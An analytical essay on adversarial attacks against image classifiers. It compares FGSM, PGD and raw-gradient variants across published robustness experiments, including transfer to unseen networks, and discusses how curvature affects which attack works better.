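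Curvature can also help the sign step. If the last term is $+\delta_1\delta_2$, FGSM gains 2.1, the maximum possible, while the raw-gradient step gains only 1.11. The gradient at the clean input is the same as before, so an attacker can't tell from it alone which step will gain more.

The loss is equally far from linear in both versions, so nonlinearity alone doesn't make FGSM fail. If a gradient entry keeps its sign throughout the box, FGSM gives that pixel its best value, even if the entry's size varies. FGSM is therefore optimal for the true loss whenever no entry changes sign in the box. When some entries do change sign, its endpoint may not even be a local maximum, a point Mucsányi and colleagues make about FGSM in general. At $(1, 1)$ in the example, the gradient is $(0, -0.9)$, so lowering the second pixel slightly would raise the loss.

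### How far from linear real networks are

Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so their scores have no smooth curvature. The scores are linear within each of a vast number of regions and change slope at the boundaries. When a step crosses many boundaries, the second-order formula describes the overall bend that these changes of slope produce.

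Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every such boundary on a straight line between two inputs. They used it to test the linear explanation of adversarial examples on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each test image, they drew one line to its FGSM counterpart, which the network classified differently, and another to a copy of the image with random changes of the same size. They then divided the number of linear pieces on each line by the line's length.

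The line between an image and its adversarial counterpart crossed many linear pieces, whereas it would lie in a single piece if the network were strictly linear between them. The FGSM lines also tended to cross more pieces than the random ones. On one of the two datasets, the median ratio of FGSM density to random density was 1.36 for ordinarily trained networks, with a quarter of images below 0.99 and a quarter above 1.76. The median was 1.22 for networks trained against PGD and 0.98 for networks trained with DiffAI, a method that aims at provable robustness. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that adversarial examples are associated with unusually nonlinear directions, the opposite of what the linear explanation would suggest. The median excess of 36 percent supports that conclusion only modestly, since the random line crossed more pieces for about a quarter of the images.

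The number of pieces also does not show how much the slope changes from one piece to the next. FGSM would work well across a thousand pieces if their slopes were nearly equal. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient in every piece along the line, weighting each piece by its length. The average error was more than 250 percent, which is strong evidence that the linearised loss predicts the actual change badly.

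The measured change in the gradient is weaker evidence that FGSM chose the wrong direction. If a gradient grew to three and a half times its original size without turning, the error would be 250 percent, but every sign would be the same and FGSM would still be optimal. The experiment measured how much the gradient changed, while the success of the sign step depends on which entries changed sign. Every FGSM step in the comparison had also succeeded in changing the label.

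Adversarial training tends to make networks more linear. In the same study, networks trained with PGD and especially with DiffAI had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not determine whether fewer pieces cause robustness or result from it.

### When no step length is enough

Carlini and Wagner, who described FGSM as designed for speed and not for optimality, tested its direction more directly by allowing it any budget it needed. For each image and chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest $\epsilon$ at which the targeted FGSM step produced that label, and recorded a failure if no $\epsilon$ worked. They did the same for the iterated sign attack, with steps of 1/256, and compared both with their own l-infinity attack, which searches for the smallest successful change.

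With randomly chosen target labels, FGSM succeeded on 42 percent of MNIST digits and 51 percent of CIFAR-10 images, while the iterated attack and Carlini and Wagner's own attack succeeded on all of them. On ImageNet, FGSM reached a random target for 2 percent of images and the least likely class for none, while the iterated attack succeeded 99 and 98 percent of the time. None of these networks had a defence. A longer step could not fix these failures, because all of FGSM's candidates lie on one line from the clean image, and for most targets that line never entered the region the network classifies as the target.

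The difference between the attacks disappeared on ImageNet when any wrong label counted as a success. All three fooled the network on every image, with an average budget of about 0.004, or one level out of 255. The first gradient was evidently accurate enough over such a short distance. In the harder tests, FGSM's averages understate the budget it needs because they cover only the images on which it succeeded. Even so, its successful random-target attacks on MNIST needed an average budget of 0.26, compared with 0.19 for the iterated attack and 0.16 for Carlini and Wagner's.

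### FGSM and PGD under the same budget

A defender usually fixes the budget and measures how many images the network still classifies correctly. Mądry and colleagues made the main comparison of this kind. On MNIST, they used a network with two convolutional layers and a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they used two residual networks, one of ordinary width and one with ten times as many filters in each layer, and a budget of 8 levels. For adversarial training, they used 40 PGD steps of 0.01 on MNIST and seven steps of 2 levels on CIFAR-10. They then attacked the trained networks with FGSM and with PGD runs of different lengths, giving every attack access to the network's gradients.

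| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Shorter PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 98.8% | 95.6% | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ordinary width, PGD-trained | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10 wide, PGD-trained | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10 ordinary width, normal training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-10 wide, normal training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

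Every network here classified fewer images correctly under PGD than under FGSM. The shorter PGD runs used 40 steps on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. The strongest used 100 steps from each of 20 random starts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10.

FGSM came much closer to PGD on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. On the wide PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, it removed 31.2 points of accuracy, about three quarters of the 41.5 removed by the strongest PGD attack. On the MNIST network, it removed 3.2 points, about a third of PGD's 9.5. The curvature argument implies a larger error on MNIST, where the budget is nearly ten times larger, though the datasets and networks also differ. Mądry and colleagues observed that with small budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find examples close to those PGD finds.

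A single step can overstate robustness even for normally trained networks, which have no defence designed to defeat it. The wide network gets about a third of images right under FGSM, but only 4.1 percent under seven smaller steps. PGD also beat FGSM without using the target's own gradients. Mądry and colleagues computed seven-step PGD perturbations on one ordinary-width network and tried them on a second with the same design and training but different initial weights. The second network got 6.6 percent of images right, compared with 27.5 percent when FGSM used that network's own gradients.

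Where the gradient is computed matters even for a single step. The same comparison included a version of FGSM that first makes a small random change to the image and then takes its sign step from there. On the normally trained wide network, this version cut accuracy to 25.1 percent, compared with 32.7 percent for plain FGSM, so FGSM is not always the best attack that uses one gradient. But on the wide PGD-trained network, the random change made the attack weaker, leaving accuracy at 60.3 percent instead of 56.1. A plausible reason is that the PGD-trained network is more linear, so the gradient at the clean image already gives a good attack direction and the random change mostly wastes perturbation budget.

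Mądry and colleagues also plotted the loss along the straight line from the clean image to each attack's final point, using five CIFAR-10 images on a normally trained network and a PGD-trained one. The loss sometimes rose faster in the FGSM direction near the clean image, but the PGD direction always gave a higher loss by the edge of the box. The two-pixel example has the same pattern, since going to $(1,1)$ raises the loss faster at first than going to $(1,-1)$ but ends far lower. Some of the perturbations they found even had a negative dot product with the clean image's gradient, so they would lower the loss under the linear approximation.

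### Whether PGD stands for all gradient attacks

PGD beats FGSM but isn't necessarily optimal, because each run ends at a local maximum and a different start may lead to a higher one. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each image until the loss stopped rising. Each image's final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

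The runs reached different maxima, which lay about as far apart as random points in the box, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. On the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the box seems to contain many separate maxima with similar loss, and any one run of PGD will probably reach one with a typical loss.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that first-order attacks, which use only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will not find much better maxima than PGD does. If the conjecture holds, a network that resists PGD resists all first-order attacks. Since nearly all optimisation in machine learning relies on first-order methods, that would cover most attacks anyone could mount in practice. They compared this with cryptography, which offers security only against attackers with limited computation.

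The conjecture is weaker than a proof of robustness, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that an isolated, much higher maximum could still exist. A hundred thousand starts are very few compared with the $2^{3072}$ corners of the box around a CIFAR-10 image. The final losses may also cluster at a low value because the model's gradients are misleading throughout the box, so that every run fails in the same way even though a successful attack exists nearby. Close agreement between runs is therefore good evidence only when there is separate reason to trust the gradients.

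Attack runs that reach similar losses can also lead to different predictions. The MNIST network's accuracy was 93.2 percent against an attack with 40 steps and one start. Increasing the number of starts to 20 lowered it to 90.4 percent, while increasing the number of steps to 100 instead lowered it to 91.8 percent. Extra steps may help partly because they let pixels move farther. A pixel that starts at one edge of its interval is 0.6 away from the other edge, and 40 steps of 0.01 can move it only 0.4.

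PGD normally maximizes cross-entropy, but a first-order attack can use a different loss, such as one based on Carlini and Wagner's comparison between class scores. On Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network, this change did not improve the attack. Accuracy was 46.8 percent after 30 steps with the alternative loss, compared with 45.8 percent after 20 ordinary PGD steps. On some later models, changing the loss makes a clear difference.

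### The gap on more recent models

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of adversarially trained models under the same set of attacks. All are fairly small networks (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked with a budget of 8/255. The strongest attack was AutoAttack, an ensemble that includes two versions of PGD with different losses (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). Of four representative models, LAS-AWP and MART were trained with ten attack steps, and N-FGSM and FGSM-RS with one.

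| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | Carlini–Wagner loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS-AWP | 82.92% | 65.86% | 56.37% | 55.20% | 51.53% | 49.46% |
| MART | 82.03% | 64.94% | 54.83% | 53.53% | 49.68% | 47.74% |
| N-FGSM | 80.35% | 60.93% | 49.83% | 48.51% | 47.37% | 44.54% |
| FGSM-RS | 83.69% | 62.00% | 47.66% | 45.96% | 46.10% | 42.80% |

FGSM leaves these models with 16 to 19 points more accuracy than AutoAttack does. It also makes FGSM-RS look slightly more robust than N-FGSM, although FGSM-RS is less robust under every stronger attack in the table. Ten PGD steps close most of the gap to AutoAttack. Another forty lower accuracy by less than two points, and AutoAttack lowers it by a further three to six.

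Running PGD for longer would probably not close that remaining gap. On LAS-AWP and MART, the attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which also uses gradients, lowers accuracy nearly four points more than 50 steps of PGD. On FGSM-RS it does no better than PGD. So PGD on cross-entropy comes close to the best gradient attack for some networks but falls clearly short for others, which makes it hard to justify treating it as a stand-in for all first-order attacks.

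The same pattern appears on larger models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models, on 1,000 images with a budget of 4/255. For eleven of these classifiers, with between 23 and 104 million parameters, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under 100 steps of PGD than under AutoAttack. The largest gap was for a wide residual network, which scored 48.4 percent under PGD and 42.4 percent under AutoAttack. It scored 2.4 points higher than a smaller transformer-based model under PGD, but 0.7 points (seven images) lower under AutoAttack.

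## Whether a white-box attack needs the sign

A white-box attacker knows both the size and the sign of every gradient entry, but FGSM discards the sizes. In a single step, this weakens the attack only if the loss is nonlinear in the input. Over several steps, an attack that keeps the sizes can match the sign-based attack and sometimes slightly beat it, though removing the sign operation from PGD without changing anything else usually makes it weaker.

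### From the raw gradient to the sign in one step

The raw-gradient step and FGSM are the two ends of one family of attacks. To get any member of the family, multiply the gradient $g$ by a scale $\lambda$ and clip each entry to the budget:

$$\delta_i(\lambda) = \max\{-\epsilon,\; \min\{\epsilon,\; \lambda g_i\}\}.$$

When the scale $\lambda$ is small, no entry of the scaled gradient reaches the budget $\epsilon$, so the step is proportional to the gradient. The largest entry reaches the budget at $\lambda = \epsilon/\max_i|g_i|$. As $\lambda$ increases further, pixels that have reached the budget stay there while the changes to the others keep growing. Once the smallest non-zero entry has also reached the budget, the step is FGSM.

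The linearised loss rises by

$$G(\lambda) = \sum_i |g_i|\,\min\{\lambda |g_i|,\; \epsilon\}.$$

No term in this sum falls as $\lambda$ grows, so the linearised gain never falls as the step moves from the raw gradient to the sign. If a smaller $\lambda$ raises the true loss more, the reason must be curvature. The slope of the gain is the sum of $g_i^2$ over the pixels that have not yet reached the edge, so the gain grows more slowly as pixels reach it, starting with those that have the largest gradient entries.

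The three-entry gradient from earlier, $g = (3, -1, 0.1)$ with a budget of 0.1, shows how little the last part of the journey adds:

| Scale λ | Step | Linearised gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.03, −0.01, 0.001) | 0.100 |
| 0.033 (raw gradient at full budget) | (0.1, −0.033, 0.003) | 0.334 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.01) | 0.401 |
| 1 (FGSM) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.410 |

Increasing the scale from 0.1 to 1 moves the third pixel ten times as far but raises the gain by only about 2 percent. Small gradient entries change sign most easily, so curvature can reduce the loss by more than this increase in scale adds. In the two-pixel example of the previous section, the true loss is highest when the first pixel has just reached the edge, then falls as the perturbation approaches that of FGSM. With the opposite curvature, FGSM is the best member of the family.

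Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa (2020), in *The Role of ‘Sign’ and ‘Direction’ of Gradient*, compared signed and raw steps experimentally. They attacked AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and the deeper ResNet-18 on several image datasets. Their raw attack, which they call FGM, adds $\epsilon$ times the gradient itself. These are some of the resulting accuracies, at two values of $\epsilon$:

| Network and dataset | Clean | FGSM, 0.05 | FGM, 0.05 | FGSM, 0.30 | FGM, 0.30 |
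|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 63.54% | 0.20% | 42.70% | 0.00% | 26.39% |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 98.23% | 84.58% | 96.95% | 7.30% | 95.18% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.43% | 1.94% | 4.00% | 3.15% | 3.01% |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 99.35% | 95.98% | 98.10% | 5.99% | 73.65% |

The two attacks did not have the same l-infinity budget, so the sign's large advantage in three of the four rows may overstate its strength. FGM changes pixel $i$ by $\epsilon|g_i|$, so if the largest gradient entry is 0.1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.30 changes no pixel by more than 0.03. The gradient also shrinks as the network gives the true class a higher probability. With two classes, an image whose true class has a probability of 0.999 has a gradient one hundredth the size of an image at 0.9, if the scores change equally fast with the pixels in both images. That may be why FGM did so little on MNIST, where both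 networks are nearly perfect.

The same mismatch undermines the paper's main claim for the raw gradient, that it fools networks with noise people can't see, because smaller changes are harder to see whatever their direction. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, accuracy under the two attacks differed by at most 0.3 points at an $\epsilon$ of 0.10 and above, but both had already reduced accuracy to about 3 percent, leaving little room for a difference.

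Agarwal and colleagues concluded that gradient magnitude alone can produce a successful single-step attack, although *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites their work as showing that it cannot. The Agarwal experiment never tested both steps under the same l-infinity budget, so neither conclusion settles which step is better within a fixed budget.

A second experiment in the paper gives clearer evidence of curvature. Agarwal and colleagues took images that a network misclassified and subtracted the step to lower the loss for the true label. Under the linearised loss, a longer step should always help more. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, subtracting the sign step cut the error rate from 74.77 percent to 40.57 percent at an $\epsilon$ of 0.05, but only to 67.02 percent at 0.30, so the longer step overshot. With the raw step, the error rate kept falling over the same range,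 from 67.59 to 47.42 percent. Agarwal and colleagues present this as a defence, but it needs the true label, which a deployed classifier does not have.

### What the sign does in repeated steps

In an iterated attack, the choice between sign and raw gradient determines how each step divides its movement among the pixels.

Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, describe the iterated sign attack as a form of steepest ascent. Steepest ascent takes the step of a given size that raises the linearised loss most, and the answer depends on how one measures size. If the step may have an $\ell_p$ norm of at most $\tau$, the best change to pixel $i$ is

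$$\tau\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \text{where } \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

For $p=2$, this is the gradient scaled to length $\tau$. For $p=\infty$, $q$ equals 1, the exponent is zero, and only the sign remains. Each step of I-FGSM is therefore FGSM on a small box around the current point.

This property still holds after clipping to the budget, just as FGSM still works after clipping to the valid pixel range, because the overlap between the small box and the budget box is also a box. Weigand and colleagues needed this fact to handle attacks that reach the edge of the budget. They proved that, as the steps become smaller, the path of I-FGSM approaches a curve along which the loss rises as fast as possible while no pixel changes faster than a fixed speed. Their theorem guarantees this only for some sequence of shrinking step sizes, so the path might approach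 a different curve for another sequence.

Their simplest example minimises $x^2/2$ in one variable, starting at $x = 1$. The ideal curve moves towards zero at constant speed and stops there. Actual sign steps have a fixed size, so they can keep jumping back and forth across the minimum. With a step size of 0.3, the points are 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1, −0.2 and so on. A raw-gradient step shrinks on its own as the slope flattens. Near a maximum of the loss, the sign attack also jumps back and forth unless it uses small steps or reduces them as it goes.

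A white-box attack does not need the sign. The budget limits the total change to each pixel, so an attacker can measure individual steps in another norm as long as clipping keeps the result within that limit. Even if each sign step raises the loss as fast as possible, the attack may not reach the highest loss. However, *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) treats the angle between the sign vector and the gradient as a drawback of the sign, but that angle measures what the step gives up under an l2 limit.

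Curvature again strongly affects which rule works better. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) finds sign-based optimisation preferable to ordinary gradient descent when the Hessian is fairly concentrated on its diagonal and its largest eigenvalue (the curvature in the most sharply curved direction) is much larger than the average. In the two-pixel example, where FGSM did badly, all the curvature is off the diagonal. The paper reports that both conditions are common in deep networks. However, a network's loss curves differently with respect to its weights than with respect to its input pixels, so evidence from training does not necessarily apply to attacks.

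Mucsányi and colleagues write in their textbook that signed and raw gradients both work, that the choice between them matters little in high dimensions, and that people usually make it on empirical grounds.

### Why plain raw-gradient PGD falls behind

Yang and colleagues tested the choice directly. Let $g_t$ be the gradient at the perturbed image after $t$ steps, and let clip now mean clipping a perturbation to the budget. They compared three updates:

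$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{signed PGD:}\quad & \delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\big)\\
\text{raw PGD:}\quad & \delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\, g_t\big)\\
\text{RGD:}\quad & u_{t+1} = u_t + \alpha\, g_t, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}(u_{t+1})
\end{aligned}
$$

The paper proposes raw gradient descent (RGD). RGD keeps a hidden perturbation $u$ that may exceed the budget, and clips only the copy it adds to the image.

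Suppose the budget is 8 levels and, for one pixel, $\alpha g_t$ equals 20 at the first step and −5 at each of the next three. Raw PGD clips the perturbation after every step, so it goes to 8, 3, −2 and −7. The first clip discards 12 of the 20 levels, which is why two weak gradients are enough to push the perturbation past zero. RGD keeps the unclipped total in a hidden value, which goes to 20, 15, 10 and 5, and clips it only to get the perturbation, which goes to 8, 8, 8 and 5. If the hidden value starts at zero, RGD's perturbation is always $\mathrm{clip}(\alpha\sum_t g_t)$, which is the one-step clipped-gradient attack applied to a running total of gradients.

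Each attack ran for seven steps on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. The step size was tuned separately for each method. Signed PGD used a random start, and the other two used a zero start.

| Update | Accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixels at the edge after 7 steps | Average move in step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed PGD | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% | 0.8 levels |
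| Raw PGD | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% | 1.2 levels |
| RGD | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% | 0.4 levels |

Raw PGD leads signed PGD at first, matches it at the third step and then falls behind. Yang and colleagues give two reasons. Without the sign, many pixels barely move, and a considerable number stay at zero. Clipping after each step also erases the size information that raw gradients were meant to preserve, because many pixels have reached the perturbation limit. RGD keeps the raw gradient but avoids the clipping problem, and it ends up strongest, which is good evidence that clipping causes much of raw PGD's weakness.

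They support the first reason with a theorem about a network with a single hidden layer, weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, and squared error as its loss. Writing $L_t$ for the loss after $t$ steps, they prove that

$$L_{t+1} - L_t \;\le\; \tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}\,|w_1^{\top}|\,|w_2|\,|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t|\,\big(\sqrt{L_{t+1}}+\sqrt{L_t}\big).$$

The theorem only sets an upper limit on the gain, so it doesn't support their inference that larger moves increase the gain and that the sign helps because it moves pixels further. A larger move raises the limit but may not raise the gain, and the inequality holds even for a move that lowers the loss.

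Yang and colleagues' own measurements count against the inference. From the fourth step on, raw PGD moves pixels further per step than signed PGD does. Yet between the third and seventh steps, it removes only 2.2 points of accuracy, compared with 3.6 for signed PGD. RGD makes the smallest moves from the third step onward and still finishes with the lowest accuracy. They note that raw PGD does not converge steadily. Perhaps pixels with large gradients keep oscillating while those with small gradients stay near zero, which would produce large average moves but little progress.

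### What the first step does and does not test

In the first-step figures, the raw gradient seems to beat the sign by 7 to 10 points, and Yang and colleagues conclude that raw updates produce strong adversarial examples early on. However, the signed attack in that column is very different from FGSM.

After the attack's first step, only 31.7 percent of pixels were at the edge, whereas FGSM puts every pixel with a non-zero gradient there. From a uniformly random start, a sign step of size $\alpha$ moves a pixel to the edge with probability $\alpha/2\epsilon$, so 31.7 percent implies a step of about five levels out of the eight allowed. The random start also moves about half the pixels in the wrong direction before the attack has computed anything. Pixels moved by 0.0167 on average in that first step, about 53 percent of the budget. The random start adds nothing to the linearised gain on average,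 so the signed step achieved only about half of FGSM's gain.

The starting point hardly matters after seven steps. Signed PGD left the model with 43.20 percent accuracy from a random start and 43.27 percent from a zero start, and RGD lowered accuracy further from both. So the difference in starting points undermines the one-step comparison but not the seven-step one.

The first column contains one fair comparison, between the two raw attacks. Both start from zero, and clipping has not yet affected a second step, so their first steps are the same clipped-gradient attack at two different scales. The smaller scale brought 24.2 percent of pixels to the edge and left 58.74 percent accuracy, while the larger brought 34.5 percent to the edge and left 55.65 percent accuracy. On this network, a single step therefore became stronger as it got closer to the sign, at least between these two scales. Yang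 and colleagues did not test FGSM itself there, so the best scale could be anywhere beyond the larger one.

### How much an attacker gains by dropping the sign

With seven steps, RGD beat signed PGD on that ResNet-18 by 0.31 points, or 31 images out of 10,000. To see whether this advantage was general, Yang and colleagues ran both attacks on publicly available robust models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in 19 combinations of model and perturbation budget. RGD lowered accuracy more than signed PGD in 17 of them and tied in the other two. The largest gap was 1.15 points, on an ImageNet ResNet-50 at 4/255, where accuracy was 29.00 percent under signed PGD and 27.85 percent under RGD.

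RGD's gains in attack strength are small but consistent, and they tend to grow with the budget. On four CIFAR-10 models, its advantage was between 0.03 and 0.36 points at 8/255 and between 0.30 and 0.82 points at 16/255. Yang and colleagues suggest that with a small budget, RGD still pushes most pixels to the edge of the allowed range, so the final perturbation keeps little information about gradient sizes.

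Raw PGD was less reliable. It beat signed PGD in four of the 19 combinations, by at most 0.44 points, and lost in the others. Its worst result was on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 16/255, where it left 19.11 percent accuracy and signed PGD left 14.19 percent. Simply deleting the sign would have overstated that model's robustness by nearly five points.

More steps reduce the advantage of RGD. When Yang and colleagues compared the attacks at 5, 10 and 20 steps with a budget of 16/255, signed PGD nearly matched RGD as the number of steps increased. They also tested RGD in APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its step size, by replacing the first two of its 100 signed steps with RGD. Across eleven models, this lowered final accuracy by between 0 and 0.33 points. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy after two steps was 21.72 percent with RGD and 24.75 percent without it. After 100 steps,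 it was 9.58 percent with RGD and 9.63 percent without it.

On networks without a defence, the sign has a slight edge. Yang and colleagues attacked a normally trained ResNet-50 (the source) for ten steps and then tried the same perturbations on other networks. Here are some of the success rates at a budget of 8/255:

| Dataset and attacked network | Signed PGD | Raw PGD | RGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: ResNet-50 (source) | **99.97%** | 96.73% | 99.30% |
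| ImageNet: DenseNet-121, normally trained | 54.52% | 24.34% | **59.42%** |
| ImageNet: WideResNet-50, adversarially trained | 12.13% | 12.55% | **12.77%** |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-50 (source) | **98.76%** | 78.99% | 98.22% |
| CIFAR-10: DenseNet-121, normally trained | 65.74% | 43.05% | **79.66%** |
| CIFAR-10: WideResNet-28, adversarially trained | 17.41% | 17.86% | **18.88%** |

Only the two source rows show white-box attacks. Signed PGD did best in both, and also in the two source tests at 16/255, beating RGD by 0.5 to 0.7 points. All three attacks fooled nearly all the source images, except raw PGD on CIFAR-10, which missed about a fifth.

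The ranking changes on networks that the attacker did not use to compute the perturbation. Across both budgets, RGD beat signed PGD by 3.5 to 14 points on normally trained targets and by 0.6 to 5.6 points on adversarially trained ones. Other replacements for the sign, such as Zhang and colleagues' Cut&Norm, are also designed mainly to improve transfer. The transfer gains are much larger than any that RGD achieved in white-box attacks, so they should not count as evidence that the sign makes white-box attacks weak.

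Yang and colleagues also used RGD to generate the examples for adversarial training, and they report higher robust accuracy than with signed PGD. A ResNet trained with five-step signed PGD kept 29.32 percent accuracy under a ten-step signed attack, while one trained with five-step RGD kept 44.67 percent. The RGD model's clean accuracy was lower, at 76.35 percent compared with 84.41. With ten training steps, robust accuracy was 38.15 percent for signed PGD and 47.16 percent for RGD. For a wide residual network trained with ten steps, RGD raised clean accuracy from 80.53 to 86.04 percent and robust accuracy from 48.33 to 52.19 percent.

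Yang and colleagues' results don't establish that removing the sign improved the training. An attack that is usually less than one point stronger is unlikely to cause a fifteen-point improvement, and the signed baseline may have been weak. Its high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy are what one would expect if the training attack didn't use enough of the budget, and doubling the number of steps improved the signed ResNet by nearly nine points. The models were also tested only with ten-step PGD, and AutoAttack might lower the figures.

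### What the sign has in its favour

The most practical advantage of the sign is that the attacker doesn't have to find the right scale for the gradient. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 makes every raw-gradient step 1,000 times longer but leaves every sign step unchanged, so a given $\alpha$ always gives the same step size in pixel values. Yang and colleagues searched step sizes from $0.2\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$, a tenfold range, to tune signed PGD, and from 1 to at least 30,000 for the raw attacks.

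Using the same scale for every test image, even if it is well tuned for uncertain images, can leave confidently classified ones almost unchanged because their gradients are much smaller. Dividing each image's gradient by its length removes this difference between images but not the differences between pixels, so a few pixels with very large gradients can still receive most of the change.

The sign may also make an attack less sensitive to defences that disturb the gradient. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. For each image, the network sampled a class and received a reward if it was right, and half of the time it guessed uniformly at random. They compared a six-layer network trained this way on CIFAR-10 with one trained with supervised learning. Their l-infinity attack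 took 100 sign steps, and their l2 attack took 250 steps of equal length along the gradient.

| Attack and budget | Accuracy, supervised | Accuracy, reinforcement-learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| l2 PGD, 2.0 | 17.59% | 69.05% |
| l-infinity PGD, 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| l2 PGD, 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% |
| l-infinity PGD, 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
| l2 PGD, 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |

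Reinforcement learning seems to give a huge improvement under the l2 attack, but the improvement nearly vanishes under the sign attack. Zou and colleagues say this is because the training disturbs the gradient's sizes and directions, and taking the sign removes much of that disturbance.

The l2 figures overstate the network's robustness. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives an l2 length of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, so every perturbation allowed in the l-infinity test at 8/255 is also allowed under an l2 budget of 2.0. Since the sign attack reduced accuracy to 15.76 percent, the true accuracy under that l2 budget can't be higher. The l2 attack left accuracy at 69.05 percent with a budget of 2.0 and 55.77 percent with a budget of 7.0, so at the larger budget it missed successful perturbations for at least 40 percent of the images.

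Other attacks confirm that the network is not robust. APGD left it with 16.71 percent accuracy, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, left it with 11.96 percent. Adversarial examples computed on the supervised network reduced its accuracy to 8.29 percent. But combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training did improve accuracy under the sign attack, to 38.49 percent at 8/255, compared with 25.08 percent for a supervised network with the same kind of adversarial training.

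It is harder to determine how much the sign contributed, because the two attacks also differed in their budgets, projections and number of steps. The l2 attack rescales every gradient, so small gradients don't shorten its steps, although Zou and colleagues give them as one reason it failed. They also found that successive gradients tended to point in slightly opposite directions on the reinforcement-learned network, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2, compared with 0.8 on the supervised one. Steps that are too long can cause such reversals by jumping back and forth across a maximum.

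The l2 attack performed poorly on the supervised network too. It left accuracy at 14.26 percent, compared with 0.29 percent for the sign attack, even though an l2 ball of radius 3.5 contains the whole 16/255 l-infinity box. Its settings may have been poor for both networks, with the disturbed gradients making the problem worse. A cleaner test would run signed PGD and RGD on the reinforcement-learned network under the same l-infinity budget, with the same number of steps and a tuned step size for each.

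## Whether the sign helps or hurts attacks on unseen models

When the gradients come from a surrogate model, ten-step attacks that keep the relative sizes of the gradient entries usually transfer better than I-FGSM, which keeps only the signs. But sign attacks that combine gradients from several steps, or from several versions of the image, close most of that gap and sometimes do better.

### When one step transferred better than many

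In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer among four ImageNet networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different initial weights, a third with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. They perturbed 1,000 images with a budget of 16 levels, kept those that the source network misclassified only after the perturbation, and counted how many also fooled another network. With FGSM, 47 to 59 percent did, compared with 30 to 46 percent for I-FGSM. FGSM transferred more often in all twelve pairings, by 10 to 21 percentage points. Repeated steps towards the least likely class fooled the source on more than 99 percent of images, but only 9 to 15 percent of those images fooled another network.

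They suggested that iterated attacks overfit, meaning the extra steps exploit details of the surrogate's weights that other networks do not share. They offered this as a possible explanation and did not test it.

Counting only the images that fool the source network also favours FGSM. It fools the source on fewer images, and those are probably the easier ones, which other networks also get wrong. When Kurakin and colleagues counted errors over all 1,000 images instead, FGSM's lead shrank to between 1 and 10 percentage points. Between the two copies of Inception v3, for example, error rates were 52 percent for FGSM and 50 or 51 percent for I-FGSM. The first count is more relevant to an attacker who can try many images on the surrogate and discard the failures, and the second to one who has to use every image.

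Some of FGSM's advantage may come from using more of the perturbation budget rather than from overfitting less. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full 16 levels, whereas in I-FGSM a pixel that keeps reversing direction ends up close to where it started. Larger perturbations transfer better. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the budget from 8 to 16 levels, the number of images that fooled the source model grew by less than 1 percent, but the number that transferred grew by more than 20 percent.

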